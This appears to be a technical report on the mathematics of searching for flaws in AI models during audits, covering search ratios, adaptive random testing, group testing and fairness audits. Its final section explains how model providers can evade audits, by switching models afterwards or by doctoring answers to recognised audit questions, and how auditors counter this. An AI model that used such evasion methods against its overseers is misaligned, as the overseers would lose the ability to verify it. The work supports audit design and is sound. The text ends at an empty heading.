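In the oldest version of the problem, a searcher on an endless road looks for a target that is an unknown distance away in an unknown direction, and has to walk back to try the other direction. An audit would be like this if the auditor had only one test environment, each line of attack changed it step by step, and the auditor had to undo all those steps before trying another.

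The searcher can walk 1 unit one way and return, then 2 the other way and return, then 4, and so on. The worst case is a target just beyond a turning point, at a distance T slightly above $2^k$. The searcher will then go $2^{k+1}$ in the other direction and come back before reaching it. The total distance is

$$2\,(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k+1}) + T \;<\; 8 \cdot 2^k + T$$

so the ratio is less than 9. Beck and Newman were the first to show that this is the best possible, according to *Competitive Search in the Line and the Star with Predictions* (2023).

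With m branches instead of two directions, the searcher visits them in rotation and goes b times as far on each trip as on the last. The same calculation gives a ratio of $1 + 2b^m/(b-1)$. This is lowest when b = m/(m − 1), where it equals

$$1 + \frac{2m^m}{(m-1)^{m-1}}$$

For two branches the ratio is again 9. For three, each trip is 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the ratio is 14.5. No fixed rule does better in either case.

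Choosing the order of the branches and the length of the first trip at random cuts these ratios by about half. The best expected ratio is the minimum over r of

$$1 + \frac{2}{m} \cdot \frac{1 + r + \dots + r^{m-1}}{\ln r}$$

For two branches this ratio is about 4.59, with trips that grow by a factor of about 3.6. For three it is about 7.73, calculated from the formula. The formula dates from the 1990s, but the proof that it is optimal for three or more branches relied on an unpublished manuscript. Ma and Yin (2026), in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm*, supply the missing step, which shows that a searcher never gains by abandoning a fixed rotation. They reconstructed the proof from handwritten notes with the help of AI. They show, for instance, that a searcher should always extend the branch searched least far so far. Ground nearer the start matters more because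 a detour raises the ratio more when the target is close.

Switching between methods rarely takes this much work in an audit of an AI model. An auditor who can save a conversation, copy the model's weights or restore a virtual machine can switch with no extra work, so the ratio is only m. A more likely case is a hosted agent that the auditor can reset at will but can't copy. Abandoning a line of attack then takes no work, but resuming it means repeating the earlier steps. Resetting removes the walk back, so the ratio is $1 + m^m/(m-1)^{m-1}$, or 5 for two methods.

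Switching sometimes takes the same effort however far the work has gone, as when an engineer has to set up another tool. *Online Searching with Turn Cost* adds a fixed amount d for each turn on the endless road and shows that the searcher can still keep the total to at most 9T + 2d. The added effort therefore matters little in a long search, but it can make up most of the total when a flaw would otherwise take little effort to find.

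The table compares the best guarantees. The row for runs with fixed budgets is calculated from Angelopoulos's formula for an auditor who may lose access without notice. The two cases have the same worst case because both compare total effort with the longest run completed so far with one method. The second row and all the figures for ten methods were also calculated for this report.

| What switching involves | 2 methods | 3 methods | 10 methods |
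|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as all progress is kept | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| A free reset, but resuming means redoing the work | 5 | 7.75 | 26.8 |
| A new run from scratch, with its budget fixed in advance | 6.75 | 9.48 | 28.5 |
| Going back, with a fixed rule | 9 | 14.5 | 52.6 |
| Going back, with random choices | 4.59 | 7.73 | 29.4 |

Kao and colleagues also cover auditors who can keep their place in only some of the methods. With three methods, and counting the effort of returning, the best fixed rule has a ratio of 14.5 if the auditor can keep one place at a time, 10 with two places, and 3 with all three. Adding the third place therefore lowers the ratio more than adding the second.

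### The price of a good average

A low expected ratio may not reassure an auditor who will carry out only one audit and has a limited budget. Basiak and colleagues therefore ask how low the average can go if no single run of the algorithm may exceed a given cap, whatever the random choices. For budgets that restart from scratch, the cap and the best average depend on the growth factor r:

$$\text{cap} = \frac{r^2}{r-1}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{r}{\ln r}, \qquad 2 \le r \le e$$

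A cap of 4 means r = 2, and the best average is then 2/ln 2, or about 2.89. An auditor who already doubles the budget can therefore get this average by choosing the first budget at random, without making the worst case worse. If r is 2.3, the cap is 4.07 and the average is 2.76. Raising the cap to 4.30 lowers the average to 2.72, which is the lowest possible even without a cap.

On the endless road, the conflict between the average and the worst case is larger. If no search may exceed 9 times the distance to the target, the best average is 5.33 times that distance. To lower the average to 4.59, the searcher has to accept travelling almost 11 times the distance in some searches.

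To prove that nothing better is possible, Basiak and colleagues let the adversary choose T at random, with each doubling of the scale equally likely. They then show that the cap limits how far an auditor can depart from growing steadily by the factor r. These averages hold only against an oblivious adversary.

### Using a hunch

Auditors often have some idea of what they will find. An earlier model may have had a similar flaw, or a quick scan may point to one method. Algorithms with predictions are designed to use such hints without depending on them. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and defines an algorithm's consistency as its ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and its robustness as its worst ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

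For budgets fixed in advance, the auditor can choose the sequence so that one budget equals the hunch. If the hunch is right, the auditor pays for that run and the shorter ones before it, so the ratio is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{a^2} + \dots = \frac{a}{a-1}$$

where a is again the growth factor. If the hunch is wrong, the ratio can be as high as a²/(a − 1), as before. Doubling gives 2 and 4. Growth by a factor of 3 gives 1.5 and 4.5, and growth by a factor of 10 gives 1.1 and 11.1. Angelopoulos and Simon report that no fixed rule offers a better trade-off.

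These guarantees reveal little about hunches that are nearly right. Suppose the auditor expects a flaw to take 80 hours and plans runs of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours. If the flaw does take 80 hours, the total is 155 hours and the ratio is 1.9. If it takes 81, the auditor needs another run of 160 hours, and the ratio rises to 3.9. Zhao and colleagues warn that the best trade-offs can be brittle in this way. A simple remedy is to make every run 10% longer. The last planned run is then 88 hours, and the ratio is about 2.1 whether the flaw takes 80 hours or 81.

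Random choices improve the trade-off considerably. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible trade-off for auditors who accept a worst expected ratio R of at least 2.885. If the prediction is right, the expected ratio can be as low as R − w, where w is the larger solution of $w e^{1/w} = R$. For R = 4 this is about 1.2, compared with 2 for the best fixed rule. The method always includes a run of exactly the predicted length and randomises the lengths of the others. But R limits only the average, so with R = 4 a single audit may still take more than 4 times the informed auditor's effort.

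If the auditor keeps their progress when switching methods, a hunch about which method will work is easier to handle. If the right method gets a share s of the auditor's time, the ratio is 1/s. With four methods, equal shares give a ratio of 4. Giving half the time to the favourite and a sixth to each of the others gives a ratio of 2 if the hunch is right and 6 if it is wrong. An auditor who spends all their time on the favourite gets a ratio of 1 if the hunch is right, but never finds the flaw if it is wrong.

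Getting a hunch may also take resources, and Zhao and colleagues say the theorems usually leave these out. If the estimate of 80 hours came from a scan that took 50 hours, the total rises from 155 hours to 205, and the ratio from 1.9 to 2.6, even though the estimate was right.

### Searching a known map

Some systems have a known layout that is neither a list nor a set of separate branches. For example, an agent's test environment might have folders, accounts and web pages connected by links, with a flaw that appears only when the agent reaches one of them. Koutsoupias, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1996), in *Searching a fixed graph*, define the search ratio for such a map. For a given route, they divide the distance travelled before reaching each place by that place's distance from the start, and take the largest result. The search ratio is the smallest value that any route can achieve.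 They prove that finding it exactly is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for all large maps.

The search is easier if returning to a place already visited adds no steps. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Lidbetter (2016) show in *The expanding search ratio of a graph* that, on a map without loops, it is then best to visit places in order of their distance from the start. In their small example, A is 3 steps from the start and B is 2, while D is 1 step beyond B and C is 2 steps beyond B. Visiting them in the order B, D, A, C takes 2, 3, 6 and 8 steps in total, so the ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 2. If the searcher visits A first, reaching B takes 5 steps instead of 2, and the ratio there is 2.5.

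In a related problem, one of n boxes holds a prize, and the boxes take different amounts of effort to open. A suitable random strategy keeps the expected ratio of blind to informed effort at (n + 1)/2 or less, however much effort each box takes. No random strategy can do better when all the boxes take equal effort, so that is the hardest case for an auditor who randomises.

### What an audit planner can use

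Being able to save and resume work can help more than a clever search order. With three methods, and when going back takes as much work as going forward, saving lowers the ratio from 14.5 to 3, while random choices lower it only to 7.73. An auditor negotiating access might therefore benefit from asking to copy and restore the system, even if that means less testing time.

The ratio also helps an auditor interpret an audit that finds nothing. An auditor who divides 3,000 hours equally among three methods, taking turns and keeping each one's progress, can rule out any flaw that one of them would have revealed within 1,000 hours. If the auditor instead uses a single method that restarts each time with double the budget, the longest completed run takes at least a quarter of the total hours, so the auditor can rule out any flaw the method would have revealed in that time. The auditor still has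 to choose when to stop, because these searches never end on a model without flaws.

The assumptions behind such conclusions may not hold for a real model. Perhaps none of the methods can reveal the flaw. More effort may also be worse than less. For example, if extra training brings out a behaviour and then erases it, a long run can miss what a shorter one would have caught.

The most doubtful assumption is that looking in the right place always reveals the flaw. Angelopoulos studies searches on m branches in which each pass over the target reveals it only with probability p. The best ratio is then at least m/(2p) and at most 1 + 8m/p². For two branches and p = 1/2, it is between 2 and 65. These bounds compare the searcher with someone who walks straight to the target and sees it on the first pass, although an informed auditor would also have to look repeatedly.

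When a flaw rarely shows up, the doubling strategy can take infinitely long on average. Suppose a run of 8 hours or more reveals the flaw half the time, and shorter runs never do. The blind auditor always reaches the 8-hour run, has a 1/2 chance of needing the 16-hour run, a 1/4 chance of needing the 32-hour run, and so on. Each of these runs adds 8 hours to the average, so the expected time is infinite. The informed auditor, who just repeats the 8-hour run, needs 16 hours on average.

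Slower growth solves this problem if the auditor knows p. With growth factor b, the expected ratio against an informed auditor who also has to repeat runs is at most

$$\frac{p^2 b^2}{(b-1)\,\bigl(1 - b(1-p)\bigr)}$$

as long as b(1 − p) is less than 1. This formula is calculated here and doesn't come from Angelopoulos's paper. It is lowest when b = 2/(2 − p), and the ratio is then 4 for every p. If a sufficiently long run reveals the flaw half the time, budgets should therefore grow by a third each time instead of doubling.

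An auditor usually doesn't know p, and any constant growth factor is too fast for some flaws. If each budget is a third larger than the last, the expected search effort is infinite for a flaw that shows in a quarter or fewer of sufficiently long runs. The auditor could instead use each budget for five runs before doubling it. By the same kind of calculation, the ratio is then about 7 for a flaw that shows half the time, and the expected effort is finite if the flaw shows in more than about 13% of sufficiently long runs.

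## What if the benchmark knows the kind of flaw but not its place?

When a normal result gives no clue about where the flaw is, every search compares badly with a fully informed auditor. If 1% of a program's possible inputs make it fail, the ratio is 100 for a tester who draws inputs at random and about 50 for the best possible search plan. For a flaw ten times rarer, both ratios are about ten times higher. If the set of possible flaws includes arbitrarily rare ones, every plan has an infinite worst-case ratio, so the ratio can't rank them.

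The remedy is to use a partly informed auditor as the benchmark, one who knows something about the flaw, such as its kind or size, but still has to search for its place. Dividing the blind auditor's effort by this auditor's effort gives a ratio that doesn't penalize the blind auditor for most of the work that no search plan could have avoided.

### The best search without knowing the place

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, calculated what such a benchmark can achieve in software testing. Among other measures, they used the F-measure, the expected number of tests needed to find the first failure. If a fraction θ of all inputs fail, random testing that can repeat inputs has an F-measure of 1/θ.

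Chen and Merkel's benchmark is a tester who knows that the failing inputs form one connected region of known size, shape and orientation, but has no information about its location. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009) explain in *Adaptive Random Testing* that such a tester should treat every location as equally likely. Chen and Merkel proved that even this tester can at best halve the F-measure of random testing. The limit also holds if there are several failing regions.

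The reason is that a test finds the flaw only if the failing region covers the tested input. Since the region fills a share θ of the space, each test can succeed for at most a share θ of the region's possible locations. After n tests, the chance of having found the flaw is therefore at most nθ, and the chance that the search is still going is at least 1 − nθ. Adding up these chances for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average length of the search. If 1/θ is a whole number N, the result is

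$$F \;\ge\; 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{2}{N}\right) + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \;=\; \frac{N+1}{2}$$

A tester achieves this minimum if no two tests cover the same possible location of the flaw. If the failing region is a square, a grid of tests spaced one side-length apart does this, because the square contains exactly one grid point wherever it lies. With a failure rate of 1%, the grid has 10 rows of 10 points, and the tester finds the failure after 50.5 tests on average. A shuffled list of 100 equal areas gives the same average, since the grid in effect divides the space into 100 such areas. A random tester needs nearly twice as many tests because many of them land close to earlier ones and rule out locations already ruled out.

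The argument leaves out the edges of the space. If the square must lie entirely inside it, 81 grid points are enough and the average falls to 41. But a tester who knows that the square can't cross an edge already knows something about where it is.

Chen and Merkel's result averages over locations, while the competitive ratio uses the worst case. If the tester runs the grid in random order against an oblivious adversary, the average and the worst case are equal, as they were for the N equal areas.

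The random tester's ratio is therefore 100 against the fully informed benchmark and 100/50.5, or 1.98, against the partly informed one. For a failure rate of θ, the second ratio is 2/(1 + θ), which is always below 2. These ratios are calculated here from the theorem. The 100 is the product of 50.5, which comes from not knowing the place, and 1.98, which comes from searching less efficiently than possible and is the only factor a better plan can reduce.

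Comparing averages understates the benefit for an auditor who wants to be nearly certain. At a failure rate of 1%, a random tester needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With the grid, 95 tests give the same chance, and 100 are always enough to see a failure.

### Spreading the tests out

Testers rarely know the shape of a failing region but may have reason to think failing inputs lie close together. For instance, if a programmer writes x + y > 3 instead of x + y > 4, the program can go wrong for every pair of numbers whose sum is above 3 and at most 4, and these pairs form a strip. If one input passes, its close neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be farther away.

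Adaptive random testing uses only this idea. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) tried one version in an earlier paper, also called *Adaptive Random Testing*. For each new test, the tester draws ten random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest input already tested, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance.

They applied the method to 12 short numerical programs in which they had planted errors, with failure rates from 0.03% to 0.18%. On nine of the programs, it needed 34% to 52% fewer tests than random testing. On the other three, it needed 11%, 2% and 1% fewer. The 52% saving is slightly beyond Chen and Merkel's limit, but within the sampling error.

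These results are easier to compare when each method's average number of tests is divided by the number the best partly informed tester would need. For a program called tanh, random testing took 558 tests on average and adaptive random testing took 307. Given the program's failure rate, the best partly informed tester would need about 276, so the ratio fell from 2.02 to 1.11, leaving almost nothing to gain from spreading the tests better. For sncndn, the two methods took 636 and 629 tests and the benchmark is about 309, so the ratio stayed above 2. These ratios, too, are calculated here. Chen, Kuo and colleagues conclude that any large further improvement must come from information about where the failures are.

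The F-measure counts tests but not the time spent choosing them. For each new test, adaptive random testing compares ten candidates with every earlier test, so a search of 1,000 tests requires about 5 million distance calculations. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors and concluded that this overhead probably rules out the method in most situations. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also objected that earlier experiments had used unreasonably high failure rates.

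In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) rejected conclusions drawn from artificial errors, since his own group's research used only real mistakes by programmers. His objection applies equally to the 12 programs in the original experiment and would apply to flaws that researchers plant in AI models.

The overhead matters less when each test is slow. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) recommends the method only if choosing a test takes considerably less time than running it. That is usually true of tests on a language model. Suppose a reply takes 10 seconds and a distance calculation takes a millionth of a second. If the method finds a flaw in 1,000 tests instead of 2,000, it saves nearly three hours of replies and adds about five seconds of calculation.

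### When a cleverer tester is too slow

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, asked how much slower a systematic tester can be before random testing becomes more efficient. They divide a program's inputs into k groups. In each group, either every input reveals the same error or no input reveals any. The systematic tester knows the groups but not which ones contain errors, and tests one input from each group in random order. The random tester ignores the groups, so it tests some repeatedly and misses others. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units, because the systematic tester has to analyse the program to identify the groups.

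Both testers aim for confidence x, meaning that the groups they have tested contain a share x of all inputs. If the groups are equal in size, the systematic tester needs xk tests. After n tests, the random tester has missed any given group with a probability of about $e^{-n/k}$, and therefore needs about k ln(1/(1 − x)) tests. For 90% confidence, the random tester needs 2.30k tests and the systematic tester needs 0.90k, a ratio of 2.56. This is the random tester's ratio against a benchmark auditor who is given the list of groups. If c, the time a systematic test takes relative to a random one, is greater than 2.56, the random tester finishes first.

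For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul prove that the break-even value is at most

$$\frac{1}{e\,x\,(1-x)}$$

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the target is 90%, a systematic test must therefore take less than 41 milliseconds. The bound comes from adding up the share of inputs that random testing is expected to leave untested. A group with a share p of the inputs is still untested after n random tests with probability at most $e^{-np}$, so its expected contribution to the untested share is at most $p e^{-np}$, which is at most 1/(en) for any p. All k groups together contribute at most k/(en), so the random tester reaches confidence x after at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The systematic tester takes xkc units of time, and setting the two equal gives the bound.

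A systematic tester who takes less than 41 milliseconds per test may still lose. With groups of equal size, the limit is about 26 milliseconds. In simulations with four different distributions of group sizes, Böhme and Paul found that the break-even value at 99% confidence was never above 7, while the bound is 37. Real tools also identify the groups imperfectly, so their break-even time per test is even lower.

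The result changes when errors are rare. Böhme and Paul also simulated a program in which most groups were tiny and 20 of the 1,000 groups contained errors. After 10,000 tests, the random tester had found fewer than 3 of the 20 on average. A systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many in the same time. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. With equal groups and c = 5, the switch comes after the random tests have covered 80% of the groups.

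### Knowing how many flaws there are

Some auditors have to find every flaw without knowing how many there are. Group testing is a model for this problem. It began with Robert Dorfman's 1943 proposal to screen military recruits for syphilis by using one test to check whether anyone in a group was infected. An AI auditor might similarly train a small model on many batches of training data at once and check whether it picks up a bad behaviour. This works only if the good batches don't hide the effect of a bad one.

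Du and Hwang (1993), in *Competitive Group Testing*, compared testers who don't know the number of defective items with a benchmark who does, but who doesn't know which items they are. Let M(d, n) be the smallest number of tests with which the benchmark can always identify d defective items among n. Let $M_A(d \mid n)$ be the largest number that algorithm A may need when it isn't given d. The algorithm is c-competitive if there is a constant a such that

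$$M_A(d \mid n) \;\le\; c \cdot M(d, n) + a \qquad \text{for } 0 \le d < n$$

A benchmark tester who knows the number of defective items needs no tests when that number is zero or n, because the number alone shows which items are defective. The added constant is therefore necessary here. Without it, a tester who runs even one test when no item is defective would have an infinite ratio. The definition leaves out the case where all n items are defective, because a tester who doesn't know the number needs at least n tests while the benchmark tester needs none.

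Du and Hwang's algorithm had a constant of 2.75. Later researchers lowered it to 2, then 1.65, then just above 1.5, and then 1.452. *An Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Competitive Group Testing*, by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), lowered it to 1.431. No algorithm can have a constant of 1.31 or less, which leaves little room for improvement.

The main part of Wu and colleagues' method starts by testing a single item. After each clean result, the tester moves to a larger group, with sizes of 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and so on. If a group contains a defective item, the tester splits the group until they find one, then moves to a smaller group size. After six clean groups in a row, the tester tests everything left at once. Like doubling budgets, the growing groups let the tester find the right scale without knowing it in advance.

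Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are defective. There are about $2^{77.8}$ possible sets of 10 items, and each test has only two outcomes, so even a benchmark auditor who knows the number of defective items needs at least 78 tests in the worst case. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues cite, there is an algorithm that needs at most 98 tests without knowing the number, so its ratio against this benchmark is at most 1.26. A fully informed auditor, who knows which items are defective, needs only 11 tests: one for each defective item and one for the other 990 together. Against that auditor, the algorithm's ratio is between 7 and 9. Most of the tests are therefore needed to find which items are defective, and not knowing how many there are adds few. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

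### From numbers to prompts

Most of the results on spreading tests come from programs whose inputs are numbers, where the distance between two inputs has an obvious meaning. Distance is harder to define for text. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a string is a valid date. If we compare strings character by character, the valid date "2019-01-31" is closer to the invalid "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24", which is also valid. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are nearly the same string, but a model may treat them very differently.

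Chen, Kuo and colleagues say that a good measure of the distance between two inputs should predict whether they will fail together. They propose listing the features that affect a program's behaviour and counting how many differ between the two inputs. For prompts, these features might include the topic, the language and whether the user claims to be an expert. But a blind auditor doesn't know which features matter, because that depends on the flaw.

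Simple distances can still help. Yoon and Feldt (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, adapted the method to prompt templates, which are prompts with gaps for a user's input. They found failures with fewer tests by using distances between strings. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It measures the distance from failures already found, because the aim is to collect different failures, not only to reach the first one quickly. But embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, and Huang and colleagues report that adaptive random testing works best with few dimensions and a compact failing region. If only one odd sentence triggers a flaw, there is no region of similar failing inputs for the method to exploit.

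The lower limit in Chen and Merkel's argument is easier to apply to AI audits than the grid is, because it doesn't use distance. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be in any of many places, and each prompt would expose it in at most 1% of those places. If normal replies give no clues, no auditor can find the flaw in fewer than 50.5 prompts on average.

A language model's normal replies often give clues about where the flaw is. For example, a hesitation or an unusual refusal may help the auditor choose the next prompt. The theorem excludes this kind of information, so an auditor who uses it may need far fewer than half as many prompts as a random search. The 50% limit therefore applies only to auditors who have no way to search except to spread their prompts out and wait for a failure, not to red-teaming in general.

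### Choosing the benchmark

The benchmark auditor may also know how likely the flaw is to be in each place. Suppose there are 100 equal areas, and records of past audits show that half of all flaws are in one particular area, with the rest spread evenly over the other 99. An auditor who knows this starts with that area and needs 26 checks on average, while one who checks all 100 areas in random order needs 50.5, or 1.94 times as many. These are averages over past flaws, so they guarantee nothing against an adversary or a new kind of flaw that appears elsewhere.

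Experimenters can partly inform auditors by giving them graded hints. The right hint depends on what the ratio is meant to measure. The table uses the examples from this section, with ratios calculated for this report. The first two rows concern random testing at a 1% failure rate, the third concerns group testing, and the last concerns the shuffled areas.

| What the benchmark knows | Benchmark's tests | Blind auditor's tests | Ratio | Question that the ratio answers |
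|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw's place | 1 | 100 | 100 | How much work does not knowing the flaw add in total? |
| Its kind (the size and shape of the failing region) | 50.5 | 100 | 1.98 | How much could a better search plan save? |
| The number of flaws | At least 78 | At most 98 | At most 1.26 | How much work does not knowing the number add? |
| The probability of each place | 26 | 50.5 | 1.94 | How much would records of past flaws save? |

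## What changes when the audited system can adapt to the audit?

All the ratios so far assume that the flaw does not change during the audit. But a company may behave differently once it knows that a regulator is checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used there to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not started to filter them systematically.

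Most theorems about this kind of behaviour concern fairness audits. In the standard case, a model approves or rejects each person, for example for a loan. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates, but can only send the model questions and read its answers.

### Estimates that survive a change of model

An auditor can estimate the gap by asking about people picked at random from each group. The number of questions needed to get within ε of the true gap is proportional to 1/ε², however large the groups are. But the company may switch to another model after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit ε-manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within ε of the true gap whatever model the company switches to. They assume that the new model comes from a known class and gives the same answers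 as the old one to every question in the audit. The auditor could catch a company that broke the second condition by asking the same questions again.

Random sampling can fail this test badly. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the model refuses everyone in one group and can give any combination of answers for the other. With ε = 0.1, the second group has 200 people and the auditor asks about a random 100 of them. The estimate is accurate, but the company can then change its answers for the other 100 and move the gap by up to 0.5.

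How well an auditor can do depends on which models the company might use. Let V be the set of models that agree with all the answers so far. If the gap varies by at most 2ε within V, the auditor can stop and report the midpoint. Otherwise, the auditor should choose the question x that leaves the least work after the less helpful answer y. The number of questions still needed is then

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V) = 1 + \min_{x}\,\max_{y}\ \mathrm{Cost}(V[x,y])$$

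where V[x,y] contains the models in V that answer y to x, and the cost is 0 once the auditor can stop. If H is the class of all models that the company might use, this strategy needs at most Cost(H) questions. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic auditor can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer.

Suppose a model refuses everyone in one group. The other group has a million members, and the model approves those whose income is above a secret cut-off. With ε = 0.05, the auditor must narrow the possible approval rates to a range of 0.1. Each question about the person in the middle of the remaining range halves it, so four questions are enough. The table compares this case with a company whose models can give any combination of answers.

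| What the company's models can do | Random questions | Best blind auditor | Informed auditor | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone above a cut-off | About 46, for a 95% chance | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Give any combination of answers | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 1 |

Cost(H) measures how many questions the best blind auditor needs. The informed auditor in the table knows the model but must still prove that the gap can't change much. If the model uses a cut-off, this takes two questions, one about an approved person just above the cut-off and one about a refused person just below it. If nearly everyone is on the same side of the cut-off, one question is enough and the ratio is 4.

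When any combination of answers is possible, the informed auditor has to ask about 900,000 people too, because the company could later change its answer for anyone left out. The ratio of 1 means only that knowing the model doesn't help, not that the audit is practical. By contrast, an ordinary estimate, valid only for the current model, would take at most about 740 random questions for a 95% chance of the same accuracy.

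Finding the best next question is usually infeasible. Yan and Zhang prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no fast algorithm can even approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|, where |H| is the number of models in the class. They therefore offer a faster method:

1. A learning program guesses the company's model.
2. The auditor finds a small set of questions that would settle the gap if the guess were right. Any model that gave the guessed answers to all of them would have nearly the same gap.
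3. The auditor asks these questions. If every answer matches the guess, the audit is over. If not, the program learns from the mismatch and guesses again.

If the program makes at most M wrong guesses and |X| is the number of people, then with probability 1 − δ the number of questions is at most proportional to

$$\mathrm{Cost}(H)\cdot M\cdot \log\frac{|H|\,M}{\delta}\cdot \log|X|$$

M can be as low as log₂|H|, so the method comes within logarithmic factors of the best deterministic audit. But in the cut-off example with δ = 0.05, these factors multiply the 4 questions by more than 5,000, so the guarantee is far weaker than what random questions achieve. In Yan and Zhang's experiments, however, which used small datasets and linear models, the method left the company less room to change the gap than the same number of random questions did.

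Yan and Zhang call their method "oracle-efficient". The oracles are learning programs that the method uses as subroutines, and the only information they have about the company's model is the answers it has given. Computer scientists also often use "oracle" for an informed auditor, which is not the meaning here.

### When the company could be using any model

If a company's models can fit any combination of answers, no audit strategy can guard against a later switch better than random sampling does. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* proves this by calculating how much room an audit leaves the company. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. The range of gaps that the company can still choose from has width

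$$2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a width of 2 means that the auditor has ruled nothing out. Asking about a tenth of each group reduces the width to 1.8, whichever people the auditor picks, because the auditor learns nothing about anyone else from an answer about one person. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses, since any combination of answers is then possible.

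Few real models can fit every possible combination, so the paper extends the result to models that can memorise a limited number of arbitrary answers and still follow a simple rule almost everywhere else. Such a model could repeat its answers from the audit while approving nearly everyone else in one group and refusing nearly everyone else in the other. Because many large models can memorise their training data and still perform well on new cases, the paper concludes that auditors of today's large models also can't do better than random sampling.

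Experiments on three datasets supported the link between a model's flexibility and the room for manipulation. They tested 500 combinations of model type and settings, with random audits of 10% of the data. On the two larger datasets, simple models such as linear classifiers left the company little room. On two of the three datasets, the most flexible models left it a range close to the maximum of 2.

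The result means that when models are flexible enough, every method that relies only on questions and answers, including random sampling, is equally poor at ruling out a later switch. The paper argues that regulators therefore need more than black-box access. Another option is to check later that the company still runs the model it submitted, as the spot checks in *IMMACULATE* do for language models.

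### Using what the company doesn't know

A company can also lie during the audit by giving the auditor doctored answers and its customers the real ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who compares the company's answers with those a reasonable model would give. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the company recognises the audit and sees all the questions before it answers any. It also assumes that honest answers always look reasonable and that at least one fair set of answers would too. If the company knows the auditor's standard, the comparison is useless, because the company can send fair answers that also look reasonable.

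The auditor therefore needs private knowledge. In their main model, the auditor has collected the right answers for a private set of cases and treats the company as dishonest if it gets too many wrong. A company that changes its answers to look fair may make enough extra errors to exceed the limit.

The auditor's chance of catching the company depends on how much the right answers differ between the groups. If they don't differ, making the company's answers fairer never pushes those answers over the limit, so the auditor never detects the change. If even the fair answers closest to the right ones are at the limit, the auditor always catches the company. For cases in between, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the probability by assuming that every reasonable model is equally likely.

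They also tested how much a company could hide when predicting employment from US census data or judging photographs of celebrities. Companies could often conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of labelled cases grew to 5,000, the amount they could hide fell to zero in only one of four experiments, where the model judged whether a person was smiling. Good models rarely differ on this, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so doctored answers can pass for ordinary errors.

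Godinot and colleagues instead hide which questions the auditor checks. The company first answers a large set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The company has to decide where to lie before it knows which answers will be read, so it is an oblivious adversary rather than an adaptive one.

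Suppose an audit covers 200 people from each of two groups. A company that knows the questions can reduce the measured gap by 0.01 by changing two of its 400 answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the questions, and the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor catches the lie about 2% of the time. Now suppose the company has to commit to answers for 2,000 people, of which a random 400 will count. It can get a 95% chance of passing by changing 220 answers, but this gives the auditor about a 37% chance of catching it. These figures follow from Godinot and colleagues' formulas.

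The 220 changes are sufficient, but a company that would accept an even chance of passing needs to change only about 10 of the 2,000 answers. This is the same proportion as 2 in 400, so the auditor's chance of catching a false answer falls back to about 2%. Hiding the questions therefore mainly hurts companies that need to be confident of passing.

On three real datasets, Godinot and colleagues calculated that hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection without the auditor having to read more answers. Hiding them helped least when one group was small, because changing a few answers then greatly changes that group's approval rate. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the people, detection remained very unlikely even when the auditor knew 50 of the true answers.

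Another defence is to ask about many similar cases in place of each original one and use the most common answer. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider this defence against a company that sees the whole history of the audit and can replace an answer with any other. The company replaces each answer with probability at most p, which must be below one half.

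Suppose an audit of an honest company would take 1,000 questions, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of failure, and similar cases always have the same true answer. Ajarra and Basu's formula then requires 34 repetitions of each question if p = 0.1 and 530 if p = 0.4. The number grows without limit as p approaches one half. The bound on p is a strong assumption, because a company that always falsifies the two answers that matter most would violate it.

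### Allowing honest updates

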